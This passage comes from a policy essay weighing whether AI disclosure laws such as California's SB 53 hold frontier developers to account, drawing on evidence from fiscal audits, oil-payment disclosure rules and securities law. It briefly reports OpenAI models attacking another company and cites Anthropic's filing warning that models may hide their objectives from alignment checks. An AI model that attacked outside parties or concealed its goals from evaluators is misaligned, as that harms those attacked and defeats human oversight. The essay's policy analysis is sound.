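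New York City did little to check whether companies were complying with Local Law 144. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department enforcing the law had received only two complaints in two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that software helped to reject them, so they are unlikely to complain. When the comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters never reached the department. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

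The penalties start at up to $500, rise to as much as $1,500, and apply to each day of use, so an employer that broke one rule every day for a year could owe more than $500,000. But employers have almost no chance of getting caught, so the expected penalty is close to zero.

The frontier laws should avoid some of these problems. They apply to a small number of well-known companies, so California can easily see who has failed to publish a framework. Checking whether a company followed its framework is much harder, and the state could end up relying on complaints for that as heavily as New York City did. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint came from a watchdog, and the Hugging Face investigation began after the victim spoke up.

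### Changes without a penalty

The new laws have clearly changed what developers publish, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's new frameworks and the training data summaries in Europe. Not all the changes made developers more open. Microsoft cited its legal obligations when it began discussing its framework less often.

Examples of a mandate changing how developers build or test models are harder to find. The best candidate is OpenAI's response to Astra, an upcoming model. In August 2026 the company said that Astra had reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity, because it might be able to carry out sophisticated attacks by itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls.

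This is how a safety framework should work. The company sets a limit, finds that a model has reached it, and stops until it has better protection. SB 53 may have helped, because it had made OpenAI's framework legally binding.

But SB 53 was also in force in February, when OpenAI interpreted its framework as requiring no extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. By August, Astra had reached a more serious level of risk than that earlier model, and OpenAI had just had to admit that its models had attacked another company. Either change could explain the pause without the law.

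OpenAI made other changes after the attack. According to Xinhua, OpenAI's August 26 report described more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that by the end of September the company had also paused training of its latest models while it reviewed incidents involving federal government websites. These changes are bigger than any that a published framework has visibly produced, and they followed an incident that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report.

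People who could penalize OpenAI did learn of the attack, including Hugging Face, attorneys general and customers. Publicity therefore seems to have mattered, but it came from a victim's disclosure and the reporting that followed. A mandate could make publicity less dependent on luck, since the next victim might not notice an attack or might keep quiet about it.

### Could the laws be working unseen?

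The lack of fines so far does little to show whether SB 53 is deterring violations or nobody is enforcing it. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely. If the law deters most violations, the chance of no fine in the first 11 months might be 95 percent, because a few companies could still violate it. If enforcement is very weak, the chance might be 99 percent. Seeing no fines would then raise the probability of weak enforcement only from 50 percent to 51 percent (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95)). Investigations also take time, and the attorney general may keep them secret.

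Evidence about conduct is more useful but scarce. If SB 53 had made developers fear exposure, they should have become more careful about explaining changes to their frameworks. Zhu found no such improvement after the law took effect. It was already in force when xAI revised its framework without explanation and OpenAI left out its promised risk tiers. There is little sign, at least in their paperwork, that these companies fear the law.

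Deterrence could be stronger where the stakes are higher. A company might be careless about a changelog but still run every test it promised for biological weapons, because skipping one would look far worse in court. Outsiders could check this only with access to internal records. Illinois's auditors will have that access from 2028, and their reports could show whether developers follow the most important parts of their frameworks.

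The first fine under SB 53 could also influence companies that weren't fined, much as Brazil's audits reduced corruption in neighbouring municipalities with local media. Every frontier developer would hear about it within hours, and even a small fine would show them that someone checks their conduct against their documents.

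## How far does evidence about governments apply to AI companies?

Most of the differences between governments and AI companies make disclosure less likely to make the companies accountable. AI companies don't face voters, they can claim trade secrets, and the risks they report on are harder to measure than money. But companies sometimes respond to disclosure laws. After Europe and Canada required oil, gas and mining companies to publish their payments to governments, those companies paid foreign governments about 12 percent more.

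### Who can punish a company?

The people an AI company puts at risk can't vote out its leaders, so findings that depend on elections, such as the defeat of corrupt Brazilian mayors after audits, don't apply to AI companies.

Companies answer to customers, investors and courts rather than voters, and customers can leave without waiting for an election. But customers mostly care how well a product works for them, and a catastrophe could hurt millions of people who never bought it. A bank that likes the code a model writes is unlikely to drop the model because its developer weakened a promise about biological weapons.

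Punishment also falls on different people. A mayor who loses an election is out of a job, but when a company is fined, its shareholders pay and the executive who skipped a safety test may lose nothing. Meehan (2023), in *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability*, argues that AI disclosure laws need a funded agency, audits by independent researchers, and financial sanctions on both companies and their leaders. Without measures like these to take the place of voters, disclosure is less likely to work.

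### Secrets and measurement

Governments keep some military spending secret, but they can't usually claim that a budget is a trade secret. An AI developer can often withhold details of its models because they would help competitors, even though outsiders may need those details to check its claims.

Courts have not settled how far trade secrets protect developers from disclosure laws. In xAI's challenge to AB 2013, the judge accepted that details of datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). A company that described its secrets more concretely than xAI did might therefore do better. The judge also did not decide whether the law is constitutional, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Trade secrets make disclosure less likely to work, but a law can limit the problem by letting an auditor see what the public can't, as Illinois does.

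The lack of a common unit may be harder to fix. A billion dollars of debt means the same thing in two countries' accounts if both follow the same accounting standards, but two developers that report a "low" risk may have run different tests and may define "low" differently. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues acknowledge in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation.

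Researchers found signs of creative accounting in governments' published figures because those figures have to add up. An AI developer's test results don't have to add up in this way, so a false result need not conflict with anything else the company publishes. Disclosure is therefore considerably less likely to work for AI developers unless someone repeats the tests or inspects the records.

### A few companies and very rare disasters

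Watching a handful of companies is easier than watching Brazil's more than 5,500 municipalities. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, cite estimates that only a few models exceeded SB 53's computing threshold when it passed. The small number makes disclosure more likely to work but its effect harder to measure, because researchers need many cases to separate a law's effect from everything else that changed.

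The feared harms are rare, which causes a similar difficulty. A government reports a deficit or surplus every year, but a careless AI developer might go many years without a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year and a disclosure law halves it. The chance of going ten years without one rises only from about 90 to 95 percent, so a decade without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that the law had helped. A company that skipped safety precautions would also probably avoid a catastrophe, and might conclude that the precautions were unnecessary.

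This slow feedback makes disclosure less likely to change companies' conduct. Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so a duty to report them would help, but SB 53 covers few incidents in which nobody gets hurt.

AI models also change faster than budgets. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a framework that it reviewed once a year could have covered both. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by requiring a transparency report with each new model. But outside checks take longer. METR's November review of Anthropic's models came out nearly four months after the date it covered. Engineers who inspect a road can expect it to be there when they finish, but a developer may have replaced a model before anyone finishes checking it. Disclosure is therefore less likely to work where it depends on outside verification.

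### When oil companies had to publish their payments

The closest example of fiscal disclosure rules that bind companies comes from oil, gas and mining. Companies pay taxes, royalties and licence fees to the countries where they extract resources, but some underpay by bribing officials or using aggressive legal methods. *Voluntary, Self-Regulatory and Mandatory Disclosure of Oil and Gas Company Payments* (Serafeim and Healy, 2015) found that few companies published their payments voluntarily, and that the share prices of affected companies fell when regulators announced that disclosure would become compulsory.

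Such laws have applied in Norway since 2014, in Britain, Canada and France since 2015, and in other European countries since 2016 or 2017. Companies must now report their payments to governments every year, broken down by project, type of payment and the public body that received the money. Rauter (2020), in *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures*, used the different starting dates to study the laws' effects.

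Rauter compared companies that had to disclose with competitors that didn't, where both extracted the same kind of resource in the same country in the same year. The payment figures came from reports by 13 host countries, not from the companies' new disclosures, so they covered the years before the laws as well as after.

Payments by the disclosing companies rose by about 12 percent relative to their competitors'. The two groups' payments had followed similar paths beforehand, which makes it more likely that the laws caused the difference.

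Public pressure seems to explain part of the rise. The rise was larger for companies that activist groups had already campaigned against and for those with the most press coverage. It was also larger in the most corrupt host countries, at about 32 percent compared with 9 percent elsewhere, perhaps because low payments look worst there. The campaign group Global Witness trained journalists and activists to use the reports and wrote a handbook on finding suspicious payments in them.

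Rauter suggests that companies feared losing customers, paying more for finance or having to offer higher wages, but the study doesn't show which of these mattered. Companies that attract campaigns may also differ from others in ways unrelated to reputation. The role of public pressure is therefore less certain than the rise in payments.

The reports also helped people question governments. NRGI's *U.S. Oil and Mining Companies to Disclose Payments to Governments* describes how citizens' groups in the Philippines used Shell's disclosures under British law to ask how their government had spent the revenue from a major oil project.

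This study is the best evidence that a disclosure mandate can change what companies do without help from voters. But the companies reported sums of money, and audit firms reviewed or attested the reports every year. Like most research on government audits, the study doesn't show what happens when organisations publish figures that nobody checks.

The laws also had drawbacks. Disclosing companies cut new investment in host countries by 28 percent relative to their competitors and won fewer oil and gas licences in Africa. Rauter found that output per well fell when companies not covered by the laws took over licences, because those companies had tended to be less productive. Rauter attributes this to the laws covering only some competitors, not to disclosure itself.

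AI laws have similar gaps. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that SB 53's computing threshold would have excluded DeepSeek's latest models in 2025, although the American government had found in tests that they were far easier to hijack than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But publishing documents costs a large developer little. Customers would have a reason to switch to an exempt competitor only if the law made the developer's models more expensive, more restricted or later to be released, which would suggest that the law had changed the developer's conduct.

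The United States shows how a mandate can be weakened. *Disclosure of Payments by Resource Extraction Issuers*, by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, records that a federal court struck down the first American rule, from 2012. Congress then overturned the second version in 2017. Lee (2020), an SEC commissioner, dissented from the third because it let companies combine their payments so much that the totals would hide information needed to fight corruption. Rauter considers project-level detail crucial for spotting suspiciously low payments, so the American rule may achieve much less than the European ones.

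### A voluntary standard for oil, gas and mining

Rauter could measure payments made before the laws by using data from the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which began in 2003. Governments join voluntarily. Companies then report what they paid, government agencies report what they received, and an accounting firm typically checks that the two match. In an AI safety test, no second party keeps separate records to compare with the developer's.

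The EITI has been better at spreading disclosure than at showing what disclosure achieves. Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala, in *Has the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative been a success?*, sort its goals into three types:

- Institutional goals, such as making transparency a global norm. It has done best on these.
- Operational goals, such as setting reporting standards and involving campaigners in overseeing the process. It has been fairly successful on some of these.
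- Developmental goals, such as reducing corruption and raising living standards. Whether it has had any effect here remains an open question.

U4's *Has the EITI been successful?*, a brief reviewing 50 evaluations, likewise finds a lack of evidence on how joining the EITI would lead to development. Much of the research can't establish whether it does. 3ie (2019), which funds and collects evaluations, found only 18 impact evaluations of transparency and accountability work in the extractive industries, most of them about the EITI. It also found two systematic reviews but had low confidence in both.

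Rustad and colleagues think many evaluations judged the EITI against more ambitious goals than it had set itself. They also note that EITI staff were reluctant to explain how transparency would lead to broader benefits. As with the EITI, more states could adopt the new AI laws and developers could publish more documents without anyone being able to show that models have become safer.

### Is securities law a better model?

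AI developers may have more in common with other large companies than with governments. Fung and colleagues also found that corporate financial reporting was one of only two policies that had become a large part of how both users and disclosers make decisions. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes using American securities law to oversee AI.

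Strauss and colleagues base their proposal on materiality. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important when deciding whether to invest. Listed companies already have to report a material cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The proposal would apply a similar rule to AI incidents, such as a model that misprices loans, and would require each company to report annually on how it manages its AI risks.

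Companies' filings to investors show why companies need clearer rules. An AI model classified 7,440 filings that reported AI-related events, rating 67 percent as positive and 18 percent as negative. Companies seem to use these filings largely to announce good news.

Strauss and colleagues say that the SEC's 2023 cyberattack rule seems to have worked, but the source they cite is the rule itself, which can't show what happened after it was issued.

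When they wrote, Anthropic and OpenAI were private companies that didn't have to report regularly to the public. Anthropic has since become a listed company, pricing its shares on November 18, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Its prospectus devoted 69,800 words to risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

Some of the warnings were unusually frank. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also said it might become less able to measure its models' alignment because they have become better at hiding their objectives. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that its models might develop too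 quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, criticises the filing for mentioning existential risk only briefly and playing down the danger. The filing did not put investors off. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion and that its shares rose on their first day of trading. Investors may have taken the risks into account and still liked the price.

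A bigger problem is that investors' interests differ from everyone else's. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but omits the harm Anthropic's products could do to other people.

Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so even perfectly informed investors might want too little safety. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but shareholders' expected loss is at most $500 million. A safety measure that removes the risk for $1 billion a year would therefore benefit society but cost shareholders more than it saves them. The oil companies' share prices show a similar conflict, because they fell when regulators announced laws that later helped host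 countries collect more money.

Audits don't solve this problem, because independent accountants audit a listed company's financial statements but not its warnings about AI risk. Securities law usefully supplements AI disclosure laws by giving companies a reason to be candid about risks to their business, but it isn't a good substitute for them.

### Disclosure as evidence for lawmakers

SB 53's defenders can reply that accountability is only one measure of success. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who regulate AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, but those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Developers hold much of the information that would help lawmakers choose. Making developers share it could lead to better laws later, even if no company is ever fined.

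Bommasani and colleagues recommended such "evidence-generating" policies before SB 53 passed. Brookings, a think tank, describes the law as a way to build an evidence base without stopping the technology's development. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the California report and the later Carnegie guide, so their endorsements are not independent.

An example with invented numbers shows why the argument is serious. Suppose strict rules would cost $10 billion and prevent all damage from AI. Without them, the damage will be $16 billion if the risk is high and nothing if it is low, and lawmakers think the two are equally likely. The expected damage is $8 billion, which is less than the rules would cost, so lawmakers don't adopt them. If disclosure revealed the true risk, they would adopt the rules only when it was high, at an expected cost of $5 billion. Disclosure would therefore save an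 expected $3 billion, even if no one were punished.

However, the information has to be true. If developers' documents revealed a high risk only half the time, the information would be worth $1.5 billion, and if they never did, it would be worth nothing. Research on budgets shows this concern is realistic, since Mozambique hid its loans from the IMF as well as from its own citizens. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement of SB 53 will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from an earlier version of the bill.

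The evidence also has to be comparable. The EITI's payment reports helped Rauter because they measured the same thing for many companies over several years. SB 53 doesn't require developers to use the same tests, so lawmakers will find it hard to tell whether one company's models are more dangerous than another's or whether the risk is growing.

Fiscal research supports the defenders on one point. When the European Union set limits on reported deficits, governments with opaque budgets did more creative accounting. Punishing developers for reporting a high risk could similarly lead them to report a lower one. SB 53 instead penalises false statements and broken commitments, which is sensible if the aim is to learn the truth.

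Budget research can't show whether disclosure leads to better laws, because most studies measured outcomes such as deficits, borrowing costs and corruption. Martínez Oriol and Ferreira did find little evidence that legislators make full use of budget data, which is not encouraging. California will soon provide a more direct test, when it begins making yearly recommendations on whether to update SB 53's definitions. If the evidence argument is right, developers' disclosures should start to influence those recommendations and the laws that follow.
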